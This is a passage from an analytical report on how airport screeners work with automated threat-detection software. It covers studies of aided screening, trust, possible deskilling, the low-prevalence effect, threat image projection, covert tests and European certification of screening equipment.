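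A fair comparison would give the same images to the software and to professional screeners, and count both hits and false alarms. This should be practical, because almost all the manufacturers in CASRA's survey had an emulator, a program that runs the detection software on stored images without a scanner. Recording which weapons the software and the screeners each missed would also be worthwhile, since two detectors with equal scores are only useful together if they miss different things.

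### Screeners and students with a choice of help

For an airport that keeps its screeners, the more important question is how they use the software's advice. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested this with guns and knives in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. They recruited 30 certified screeners and 31 students who had never inspected baggage, then excluded one student who performed poorly. Half of each group had an aid, so there were 15 people in each of the four conditions.

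Participants had up to 20 seconds to inspect each of 265 greyscale images, half of which contained a weapon. Before rejecting a bag, they had to click on the suspicious object. Those with an aid could switch at any time between no help, a red frame around the whole bag, and a red frame around the suspected weapon.

The aid was simulated and 75% reliable. It never missed a bag with a weapon, but it sometimes alarmed on a harmless bag and sometimes marked the wrong object in a bag that contained a weapon. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

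Chavaillaz and colleagues report sensitivity (d′) and the criterion, from which the formulas given earlier yield approximate hit and false-alarm rates. The middle column, the share of weapons that participants clicked on correctly, is their own figure:

| | Bags with a weapon rejected (calculated) | Weapons correctly marked | Harmless bags rejected (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners without the aid | 76% | 74% | 6% |
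| Screeners with the aid | 84% | 78% | 9% |
| Students without the aid | 48% | 42% | 11% |
| Students with the aid | 67% | 57% | 15% |

The aid raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49. The screeners' d′ hardly changed, at 2.29 without the aid and 2.33 with it. Chavaillaz and colleagues conclude that novices benefit more, though the difference between the groups in d′ narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was clearer in how often they marked the weapon correctly. Students improved by 15 percentage points and screeners by four, but the screeners' gain was too small to be reliable.

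The aid made screeners more willing to reject bags, which gave them more hits but also more false alarms. The paper's discussion describes the opposite shift, but its table of averages shows more rejections with the aid. Since missing a gun is much worse than searching a bag needlessly, an airport might well welcome the change even though d′ barely changed.

Some of the extra hits with the aid were probably lucky. The share of weapon bags that screeners rejected was higher than the share of weapons they marked correctly, by about two percentage points without the aid and about six with it. The gap probably grew because screeners sometimes accepted a frame around the wrong object. At a checkpoint, a search might still find the weapon if it covered the whole bag.

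The screeners also missed about one weapon in six, although the aid detected something in every bag that contained one. In some cases they had switched the aid off, and three of the 15 screeners never used it. In others the aid had framed the wrong object. Even so, guns and knives are supposed to be the easy case for on-screen resolution because they are recognisable, and here too screeners who could overrule the aid identified fewer of the bags with weapons than it did.

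Searching every bag with an alarm would have found all the weapons. If the aid's two kinds of error were equally common, screeners would also have searched at least a quarter of the harmless bags, compared with about 9% when they used the aid but decided for themselves. Manufacturers report a much lower false-alarm rate for commercial software, but that software also misses weapons, which this aid never did. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest studying what people do when the aid misses something.

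### Trust, or just better eyesight for baggage

Screeners in the experiment agreed with the aid more often than students did. They rejected 76% of the bags it flagged, compared with 58% for students, and cleared 96% of the bags it did not flag, compared with 88%. Both groups rated their trust in the aid at about 4 out of 7. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts can judge an aid's reliability more accurately and so follow its correct advice more often.

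At least the second difference has a simpler explanation. Because the aid never missed a weapon, every bag on which it reported no target was harmless. Screeners without an aid already cleared about 94% of harmless bags, and students without an aid cleared about 89%, so both groups would have agreed with the message about as often if they had ignored it. Skill also partly explains screeners' higher agreement with alarms, since someone who can see the gun will reject the bag whatever the aid reports.

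An airport that wants to monitor how its staff use an APIDS can't tell from the rate of agreement alone whether a screener trusts the software or is simply good at the job. It could tell by comparing how the same screener responds to similar images with and without the software.

Explaining the software to screeners doesn't seem to be enough to make them understand its decisions. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about an APIDS and asked them to explain images in which it had made correct or incorrect suggestions. Those with detailed information knew more facts about the system, but their explanations were no better and they did not trust it more. Within that group, screeners who liked working with technology tended to trust the system more. The researchers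 suggest discussing real examples of the system's decisions with screeners and letting them practise with it. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

CASRA has also run an eye-tracking experiment on how an APIDS affects the way screeners search an image, including how long they look at threats. The recordings could show whether screeners with an APIDS still search the parts of a bag that it hasn't marked. CASRA promised to share the findings once it had analysed the data, but it appears not to have published them by autumn 2026.

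## Whether relying on the machine weakens screeners' own skill

The worry about deskilling is that screeners who have worked with automated detection for a long time would find fewer threats without it than they did before the airport installed it. The eye-tracking in CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) can show whether an APIDS changes where screeners look while it is running, but not how their skill changes over months.

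### Lost skill and over-reliance

Deskilling is easy to confuse with over-reliance, which happens while the machine is on. If someone switched the machine off, a screener who had only relied on it too much would do as well as ever, whereas a screener who had lost skill would not. Suppose that screeners find half of a set of IEDs before their airport gets a machine. Six months later, with invented numbers, they might do this:

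| | Before the machine | Machine on, bombs unmarked | Machine switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance only | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Lost skill only | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Both | 50% | 30% | 40% |

The first two rows look the same as long as the machine is running, so omission errors can't show that screeners have lost skill.

A loss of this size would do little harm while the machine was working. With the 80/5 machine and a search of every alarmed bag, the joint hit rate would fall from 90% to 88% if screeners found 40% of unmarked bombs instead of 50%. The loss would be the full ten points if the machine broke down or a screener moved to a lane without one. ICAO tells authorities to prepare for both situations and to maintain skills that staff don't need every day, such as the full hand search of a passenger at a checkpoint that normally uses body scanners.

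### Less practice at finding explosives

An EDSCB doesn't reduce the number of images that screeners inspect, but it does reduce their practice at noticing an explosive for themselves, because most explosives now arrive with a frame around them. In the earlier example of 10,000 bags with 150 simulated explosives, and assuming that the machine marks test images as it would real explosives, screeners would see:

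| Arrangement | Images inspected | Explosives seen without a frame |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 10,000 | 150 |
| 80/5 machine, every image inspected | 10,000 | 30 |
| Alarm-only viewing, with an APIDS that alarms on 5% of bags | About 1,100 | 1 or 2 |

If screeners viewed only the bags that set off an alarm, the one or two unframed explosives they saw would be in bags that the APIDS had flagged for something else. Random alarms on a tenth of the remaining bags would add about three more unframed explosives.

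Feedback would also become less useful. Screeners at work get feedback mainly from TIP, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* links this feedback to motivation and, through motivation, to performance. But a screener who rejects a framed test image gets the same confirmation whether they recognised the explosive or just followed the frame.

Alarm-only viewing does not necessarily reduce the number of images each screener sees. If an airport cuts staff and sends the remaining screeners images from more lanes, they may inspect as many as before, but they would still get almost no practice at searching unmarked images. If the airport keeps its staff, screeners will have long gaps between images. Simpson, in *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation*, expects long periods of low engagement interrupted by difficult decisions, and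 warns that performance could be "quietly eroded". Simpson directs training at Smiths Detection, which itself sells software for alarm-only viewing.

Using the machine could also improve screeners' skill. When it frames a bare explosive and the screener then receives confirmation that it was one, the screener sees what such material looks like. Screeners who rarely recognised bare explosives before the machine was introduced have little skill to lose and might gain some. Trained screeners have more skill to lose with IEDs, which they already detect well.

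### No direct test with screeners

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures deskilling in baggage screeners. Such a study would have to test the same screeners without the machine before and after months of using it, or compare similar airports with and without EDSCBs.

The Swiss experiments, such as the one by Huegli and colleagues in 2022, show only how much the machine helps screeners while they are using it. Comparing the two airports in the 2018 experiments can't show whether relying on the machine weakens screeners' own skill, because a difference in unaided detection between the two groups could have come from experience as easily as from familiarity with automation.

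Officers who screen hold baggage in the United States would be a good group to study, since for many years they have seen only images that raised an alarm. Testing them and similarly trained cabin screeners on unmarked images would be cheap, but it would not be conclusive because the two jobs differ in other ways.

New recruits who rely on the machine might never acquire the skill in the first place. Passenger Terminal Today's *Researchers find visual inspection experience is essential* (2024) describes a Queensland University of Technology study that recorded the eye movements of 39 screeners at work in an Australian airport. Beginners needed about six months on the job before they solved problems much as experienced screeners did, for example by changing how the image was displayed or asking a colleague. The study did not test what happens if software makes most of the decisions during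 those six months.

### What training builds, and what happens without it

Chavaillaz and colleagues cite several studies as showing that screeners need initial and recurrent computer-based training to achieve high detection and keep it. The evidence for achieving it is strong. At two mid-sized European airports, 372 screeners trained for about 20 minutes a week. About half used X-Ray Tutor, an adaptive program that Schwaninger helped to develop, which shows threats from harder angles and in fuller bags as the trainee improves. The others used conventional programs with fewer images. All of them took a test without automated detection at the start, after three months and after six. The improvement over the first three months, in standard deviations, was:

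| | Threats included in the adaptive program | Similar threats not included |
|---|---|---|
| Airport 1, adaptive program | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Airport 2, adaptive program | 1.77 | 1.24 |

At the first airport, the screeners with the conventional program did not improve. At the second, which used a different conventional program, they improved by about 0.2 to 0.3. IEDs were the hardest threats to detect at the start, but after six months of adaptive training, screeners detected them as well as they detected guns. The IEDs were complete bombs with wires and a detonator, so the result doesn't extend to bare explosives.

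The results from the conventional groups are the most relevant to deskilling. These screeners kept working for the whole six months, and their detection hardly changed. If months of inspecting passengers' bags improve detection so little, then inspecting fewer bags, or bags with frames on them, may not weaken it much, provided that good training continues. This conclusion is uncertain, because work might preserve a skill that it no longer improves.

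A larger analysis, funded by the Canadian screening authority CATSA, followed 5,717 screeners over four years. They took a test every year and did different amounts of training in between. Detection of guns, knives, IEDs and other items rose strongly with training, both across different screeners and for the same screeners over time. Conscientious screeners may both train more and learn more, which would exaggerate the effect of training more in the comparison across screeners than in the comparison over time.

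Neither project had a group that stopped training, so they don't show how fast detection declines without it. According to the *Screener Accreditation Scheme factsheet* from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, existing screeners who were exempt from the scheme's entry requirements lose the exemption if they fall short on continuing training for more than 24 months. They must then complete a certificate course and 40 hours of on-the-job training. The 24-month limit looks like an administrative choice, and nothing suggests that it was based on measurements of how fast skill declines.

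The closest data on interrupted practice come from breast screening, which the United Kingdom suspended early in the pandemic, according to the Society of Radiographers' *Radiography at home*. Michalopoulou analysed eight rounds of a standard test taken by 4,906 people who read mammograms. In the lockdown round, they detected unusually many cancers but also marked unusually many healthy women for recall. This looks more like a greater readiness to call an image suspicious than a loss of skill, whereas the worry at a checkpoint is that screeners would miss more threats. But stress or the choice of test images could also explain the result, and a few months may be too short for skill to decay much.

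### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Medicine has come closer to a direct test. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

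The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records didn't capture. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

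Even on days with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved a few months earlier with no software at all. Either they had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else was lowering detection on all days. The fall was largest at the centre that had started with the highest rate, as one would expect if its early result had been partly luck. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori (2025) said it was designed to generate hypotheses.

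A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
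|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is too wide to rule out a fall to about 23%, a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The software didn't help them either, so they may not have relied on it enough to become dependent.

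Pedersen and colleagues note that when researchers measured unaided detection, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A loss of skill that appears during use and disappears afterwards would fit both studies. It would also be less alarming for an airport than a lasting loss, unless the machine failed in the middle of a shift.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection without the software did not decline, although doctors may improve over that time for other reasons.

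Even if the loss of skill among these doctors were well established, it would be weak evidence about screeners. A doctor has to steer the camera and expose each part of the bowel, while a screener receives a finished image. The polyp software also marks what the doctor is looking for, whereas a screener with an EDSCB must still search every bag for guns and knives without help. Screeners also have compulsory training and test images, which should protect their skill. However, the Polish doctors still worked without the software on some days, while at an airport the machine is always on, which could make the loss greater among screeners.

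### Whether training and test images can replace the lost practice

Supporters of automation can reply that airports already have the means to keep up screeners' skills. The practice needed looks modest. A screener who inspects images for ten hours a week, at six seconds each, sees 6,000 images. If 1.5% of them contained simulated explosives, that would be 90 images, and an 80/5 machine would put a frame on 72 of them. A 20-minute session with X-Ray Tutor shows 150 to 300 images, so if a third of them contained explosives, one session a week would replace most or all of the lost practice.

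This works only if the training images have no frames, and the same is true of TIP. If the machine marks the inserted threats, a screener can score well by following the marks, and a decline in skill would not show up in the results. An airport could leave the frames off some test images, but only where screeners still inspect bags that raise no alarm. If screeners see only the bags that raise an alarm, almost all unaided practice would have to take place in the training room.

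In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend much the same for hospitals, with scheduled periods of work or simulation without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. They think people can safely practise a task less once a machine does it reliably, provided the institution preserves the skills it would need if the machine were absent or wrong. By that reasoning, airports should decide which skills to keep. Recognising IEDs is clearly one, since screeners find many that the machine misses. Judging bare explosives by eye may not be worth much training if every bag that triggers an alarm is searched.

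Staff also have to do the training. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Aviation Security* (2020) that TSA checked each year whether screeners at each airport had completed their training, but did not look across years for airports that repeatedly fell short. Checking completion is also a poor substitute for measuring skill, as the results of screeners trained with conventional programs showed.

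### A study that would settle it

An authority about to install new machines could randomly choose some airports to receive them a year before the others. All screeners would take a test without automated detection before the first installation, and again after six and twelve months, with new images of equal difficulty each time. If unaided detection fell only where screeners had the machine, the machine would be the likely cause. Comparison with the delayed group would account for the changes over time that make the Polish result hard to interpret.

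The test should include guns and knives as well as IEDs and bare explosives. An EDSCB doesn't mark weapons, so lost practice should mainly affect the detection of explosives. If screeners became equally worse at detecting all of these items, fatigue or poor morale would be a better explanation. Researchers would also need to report dₐ to avoid mistaking a greater reluctance to reject bags for lost ability.

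About 175 screeners in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, roughly a third of the smallest gain from adaptive training in the table above. A study of that size is easily feasible, because CATSA's analysis covered thousands of screeners who were taking an annual test anyway. Half of each group could also train regularly on unmarked images, which would show whether such practice prevents a loss. At the end, the screeners with the machine could work without it for a month and retake the test to find out whether any lost skill comes back.

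CATSA could start on a smaller scale by testing participating screeners on unmarked images before and after its planned airport trial of alarm-only viewing. This would add little to the trial's cost, though a short trial could miss a slow decline in skill.

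## Rare threats and how far the experiments apply at real checkpoints

Tests of screeners contain far more threats than passengers' bags do, and people search differently when they expect to find something. At a working checkpoint, nearly every threat a screener sees comes from threat image projection (TIP) or a covert test. The main recent experiments on aided screening used several times as many:

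| | Images with any threat | Images with an explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Working checkpoint, including tests | 2–4% | 1–2% |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2022 | 12.5% | 4% |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2025 | 24% | 12% |

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in visual search in 2005. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer in such experiments can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

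People might miss more targets when targets are rare because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one, because they stop searching sooner, or because they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this with simulated baggage (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2010, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*). They first put a target in 98% of the images. People demanded less evidence before reporting a target and raised more false alarms, but they did not rush their "yes" answers, even though these were now very frequent. This counts against the idea that people miss rare targets simply because they get into the habit of giving the same answer quickly. When the proportion of images with targets changed, so did the amount of evidence people demanded and how long they searched before giving up, but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did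 not.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most of them between a prevalence of 2–5% and one of about 50%. At low prevalence, the criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. Smaller studies reported larger criterion shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average shift.

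Stopping the search earlier is harder to separate from a loss of sensitivity. Donnelly and colleagues report that people look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare. People can't recognise a threat they never look at, so sensitivity should fall a little, and the confidence interval is compatible with a small fall. Eye-tracking by Sterchi and colleagues suggests that telling screeners to reject bags more readily would not fully fix this. The instruction changed what screeners decided about the objects they saw, but not how often they overlooked one.

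The rarity of a particular kind of object also affects how often people find it. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from a smartphone game in which players search X-ray images of bags. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of 30 items that hardly ever appeared. Half of all the bags contained something to find, so players had good reason to search carefully. Detection depended on the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each halving of the frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. However, the players were not screeners and had no training in recognising the rarest items.

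### Rare threats and trained screeners

Training does not remove the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 new American screeners at the end of their training. The screeners worked through three blocks of images in which at most 5% contained a threat, then a block with 50%, then another with few threats. They detected a larger share of the threats in the 50% block. They also did better in the last block than in the first three, so some of their readiness to report threats carried over. Only the 50% block included feedback, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from prevalence alone.

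Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested 71 experienced and less experienced screeners at a European airport, in a study included in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Each screener inspected images for an hour on two days, three to five weeks apart. On one day half the images contained a gun, a knife or an IED, and on the other day one in eight did. With fewer threats, the screeners had lower hit and false-alarm rates and cleared harmless bags faster.

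The screeners' d′ was higher when threats were rare, which would mean that they detected threats better while working faster. That is implausible. The researchers concluded that only the criterion had changed, and estimated a slope of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.89). Their conclusion is reasonable but slightly circular, because they estimated the slope by assuming that ability stayed the same. If the true slope were lower, the same results would reflect some loss of ability.

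A screener who adopts a stricter criterion can miss many more threats without becoming any worse at telling threats from harmless bags. Suppose a screener finds 80% of threats and rejects 10% of harmless bags. With a slope of 0.65, a criterion strict enough to reject only 3% of harmless bags would lower the hit rate to 67%.

The researchers told the screeners how common threats would be, but the effect still took time to develop. The false-alarm rate fell between the first and second 20 minutes on the day with few threats, rose on the day with many, and then settled. Screeners evidently learn how common threats are from the images they see. A short test at an unusual prevalence may therefore partly measure the habits screeners bring from work.

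### Which way the bias runs for aided screening

No published experiment seems to have given professional screeners an explosive detection system and varied only how common threats were. The direction of the bias therefore has to come from a chain of steps, some with much better support than others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Screeners report fewer threats when threats are rarer | Experiments with professionals, without an automated aid |
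| Rarer threats make a smaller share of alarms correct | Arithmetic |
| People uphold fewer alarms when fewer are correct | Experiments with professionals at PPVs of .3 and .5, and with students from .1 to .9 |
| People check less when the machine's misses are rarer | Experiments with students |
| Screeners at checkpoints dismiss more correct alarms and miss more unmarked bombs than in the simulator | Inference from the other steps |

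In the 2022 experiment, 26% of alarms were correct, and about one in 85 images without an alarm contained a bomb. If 1.5% of bags contained explosives, only 11% of the same machine's alarms would be correct, and about one in 240 bags without an alarm would contain an explosive. The answer "no threat" would therefore be correct more often, both for bags with an alarm and for bags without one.

The earlier formulas give a rough idea of how much this could matter. After an alarm, an ideal screener who weighed the two errors as before would demand evidence about 2.9 times as strong. Bartlett and McCarley's participants moved their criterion only about half as far as they should have, so suppose that screeners do the same. For the group that saw electronics in the bag, the results would be:

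| | 4% bombs, from the test | 1.5% bombs, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms upheld | 46% | 31% |
| Unmarked bombs found | 18% | 7% |
| Bombs sent to search, alarms resolved on screen | 39% | 25% |
| Bombs sent to search, every alarm searched | 80% | 77% |

The advantage of searching every alarmed bag would grow from 41 to 52 percentage points. On this reasoning, the experiments overstate how well on-screen resolution works at a checkpoint. They also slightly overstate how well automated decision works, because screeners would find fewer of the bombs that raise no alarm. The number of extra searches would hardly change, since screeners in the test already cleared 92% of false alarms.

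These estimates assume bell curves of equal width, and a wider curve for bombs would make the fall smaller. They also assume that screeners adjusted to the 4% in the test. The main test gave no feedback, so some screeners may have kept the stricter criterion they use at work. If so, the measured 46% already includes part of the fall.

The effect may also be weaker at checkpoints, where screeners don't get feedback on every bag. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. The researchers warn that such experiments may overstate the effect in workplaces where people get little immediate feedback. TIP gives screeners feedback on the threats it inserts, including those they miss, but doesn't confirm that they were right to clear an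 ordinary bag.

The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is not. An experiment could measure the size by giving two groups of screeners the same machine and the same 16 bombs, and adding harmless images for one group until explosives made up 1.5% of the images it saw. That group would have to inspect about 1,070 images, which would take just under two hours at six seconds each.

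### What threat image projection measures

TIP records how screeners perform during normal work, so it is the obvious check on the simulator. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 inserted threats that 728 screeners saw at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The system put a threat into 2.9% of images.

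They first asked whether TIP gives a consistent score. They split each screener's results at random into two halves and compared the hit rates. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences and not chance. It rises with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of a score and r₂ is the reliability of a score based on k times as many images. In the first half-year, 93 images gave a reliability of .7, so three times as many images would give about .88. Buser and colleagues consider .7 enough for comparing groups but want at least .8 when a low score has consequences for the screener.

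By the last half-year, a reliability of .7 required 189 images and .9 required 728, more than any screener had seen. The average hit rate had risen to about 90% or above, leaving little room for screeners to differ. They may have become more skilled, or may have learned to recognise stored threats they saw repeatedly, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. TIP data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

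Screeners can also recognise some inserted threats because the images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from the airport where they worked. They judged that 24% contained a visible flaw, such as a threat that seemed to pass through a solid object, and that 26% showed an implausible scene. About a third had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inserted into bags.

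If a third of inserted threats look artificial, screeners see convincing ones in only about 1.9% of images at a TIP rate of 2.9%. Scanners that let passengers leave electronics packed should help, because passengers put fewer loose items in trays.

Which threats TIP inserts may matter more than how many. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters, and the researchers scattered extra targets with feedback among the ordinary trials, much as TIP does. The students found more of the rare letters that resembled the extra targets. When all the extra targets were one letter, the students got no better at finding the other.

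At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about 60–65% of the images in the library showed IEDs. The rest showed guns, knives and other items, and there was no separate category for bare explosives. If the result with letters carries over to baggage, such a library would do little to keep screeners alert to bare explosives, the threats on which they most often overrule the machine.

TIP also measured only hits at this airport. The system counted rejected bags without an inserted threat, but this count was not a false-alarm rate because screeners had rejected many of these bags for liquids or for electronics left inside. A rise in the TIP hit rate could therefore mean better detection or just more rejections. An airport that compared TIP scores before and after installing automated detection would have the same problem.

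TIP can still test whether a simulator result holds at work. In the simulator, screeners kept up their detection for a full hour. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance* also includes a four-month field study of 41 screeners working in a remote room, some for up to an hour at a time. Their TIP hit rate fell over a session only when they were inspecting many images per minute. The simulator result therefore held under normal conditions but did not show the effect of a heavy workload. The experiments on alarms also had no queue, so they could miss a similar effect.

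### Whether the machine alarms on projected threats

The scanners in the four-year study had no automated explosive detection, so the study can't show how well screeners work with it. Whether TIP could show this depends on how the detection software handles a projected threat. TIP adds the threat to the image, but the software analyses the scanner's measurements of the real bag, which contain no threat. The software will presumably not mark the threat unless the manufacturer adds it to those measurements or stores an alarm with the threat image.

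The same TIP hit rate would then mean quite different things:

| What the machine does with inserted explosives | What the hit rate measures |
|---|---|
| Never marks them | How often screeners find explosives that raise no alarm |
| Always marks them | How often screeners uphold correct alarms |
| Marks them as often as real ones | The joint hit rate of screener and machine |

Under the first arrangement, screeners would also learn to dismiss alarms. The earlier examples, in which one alarm in five from the 80/5 machine was correct, assumed that it marks test explosives as it would real ones. If it never marks inserted threats, only covert tests can produce a correct alarm. Buser and colleagues' figures imply about one covert test for every 35,000 bags, so the 80/5 machine would give roughly 2,200 false alarms for each correct one. Screeners would learn from TIP that threats never have a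 frame around them, and from their ordinary work that frames are almost always wrong.

Little research on TIP has addressed this question. An airport should settle it with the manufacturer before using TIP scores to choose between on-screen resolution and automated decision.

A different kind of TIP, used mainly for hold baggage, could avoid the problem by inserting a complete image of a bag that was scanned with a threat inside. The image could keep the machine's original result, whether it raised an alarm or missed the threat. Buser and colleagues add that operators can remove unrealistic images beforehand and can insert harmless bags to measure false alarms. But unlike screeners in a remote room, a screener at a checkpoint lane who can see the belt would notice that the bag on the screen is not the one in the machine.

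### What covert tests have found

Covert tests use physical objects, so a machine can respond to them as it would to a real threat. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,184 covert tests (their paper also gives 1,194) of baggage screening at the European airport's X-ray position between 2015 and 2019. Most involved IEDs, and screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. The screeners' TIP hit rates were around 90%, an overestimate of how well they detected real objects.

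But screeners with higher TIP hit rates were more likely to pass covert tests. A hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 46% higher odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance of passing to about 85%. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a correlation of .31 in one dataset and none in another. TIP therefore seems suitable for comparing groups of screeners on machines without automated detection, but a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

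The best-known American result is far worse. The TSA failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in an internal Department of Homeland Security test in 2015, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. The paper *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also cites a miss rate "as high as" 95% for baggage screeners, alongside laboratory results on rare targets.

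This comparison is misleading. A covert test can fail at the body scanner, the monitor or the search table, and the 95% failure rate doesn't separate these or show how many failures a laboratory would attribute to low prevalence. The difference between 5% found in the United States and 79% in Europe is equally weak evidence about the two groups of screeners, because test designers decide how difficult a test is. In the European data, the odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest.

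The TSA has at times tested much more often. Police Magazine reported that the agency was running covert tests every day at every American airport and sending screeners who missed simulated bomb parts for remedial training. Results from that many tests, sorted by whether the machine alarmed and whether the screener cleared the alarm, would come closer than any experiment to showing how often screeners at work dismiss correct alarms.

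The European airport's 1,184 tests over four years come to about 300 a year. At that rate, a single airport would need roughly two years to complete the 300 tests of each procedure estimated earlier, provided that it used explosives or realistic substitutes in every test. Several airports could finish in months by pooling their results, as long as they agreed on how difficult the tests should be.

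## What European certification tests

Before an airport can use a machine to screen bags, the machine has passed a European laboratory test, which measures how often it alarms on explosives and on harmless items. The laboratory doesn't measure what screeners do with those alarms, and no published European rule requires anyone else to measure it before the machine goes into use. A covert test checks the machine and the screener together, but an airport can run one only after it has bought the machine.

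### Who sets the standards and who approves the machines

The European Commission sets the standards. Its public regulation describes the requirements for cabin scanners in general terms, such as detecting explosives whatever their shape or orientation. The detection thresholds are confidential, and manufacturers have to ask their national authority for them.

ECAC coordinates the tests through its Common Evaluation Process. ECAC (2025) lists seven test centres, two in Germany and one each in Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and the United States. They don't all do the same work. The French centre, for instance, can fully test cabin scanners against C1 and C2, but for C3 it can only re-test new software on data from earlier tests.

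ECAC states on its website that the evaluation "does not constitute an approval or certification of the equipment by ECAC", though SeeTrue and Smiths Detection both described their passes as "ECAC certification". In the EU, the Commission approves equipment by granting it the EU Stamp. A machine that passes the evaluation automatically gets a provisional stamp, so airports can install it before the Commission makes its final decision. The Commission can later suspend the stamp if it learns that the machine doesn't meet its standard. Airports may keep using the machine during a suspension, with extra measures to compensate where necessary.

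EU states may impose stricter requirements or run their own approval schemes, provided they notify the Commission. Britain has left the EU but still takes part in ECAC's process. The Department for Transport's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* approves C1 machines for use in airports, but C2 and C3 machines first need special approval from the department.

### The proposal for a single EU certificate

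Before 2009, national laboratories tested equipment by different methods, which was expensive for manufacturers and left states without a test centre unsure what they were buying. Peral Pecharromán (2014), in *ECAC Common Evaluation Process of Security Equipment*, gives these as the reasons for a common process, which ECAC launched in August of that year. But no state had to accept the results. In a 2012 survey of EU and neighbouring states, 20 of 27 respondents accepted an ECAC pass when buying equipment, 12 accepted another state's approval, and seven asked for approval by a body of their own. Five accepted American approval, and one had no requirement at all. (Respondents could give more than one answer.)

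The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2016) reports this survey in support of a proposed regulation that would have created a single EU certificate. The regulation's aim was mainly commercial. A manufacturer that sold a machine in one country could have to get it tested again to sell it in another, which the Commission thought put European companies at a disadvantage.

The Commission created today's common approval, the EU Stamp, in January 2020 by amending its existing security rules rather than through the 2016 proposal. The amendment made ECAC's evaluation the main way to get the stamp. The stamp does much of what the 2016 proposal was meant to do, although states can still opt out of recognising each other's equipment. Neither measure addresses how screeners use the machines. The 2016 proposal expressly left the performance standards unchanged and dealt only with who would have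 to accept the test results.

### From a test request to the published list

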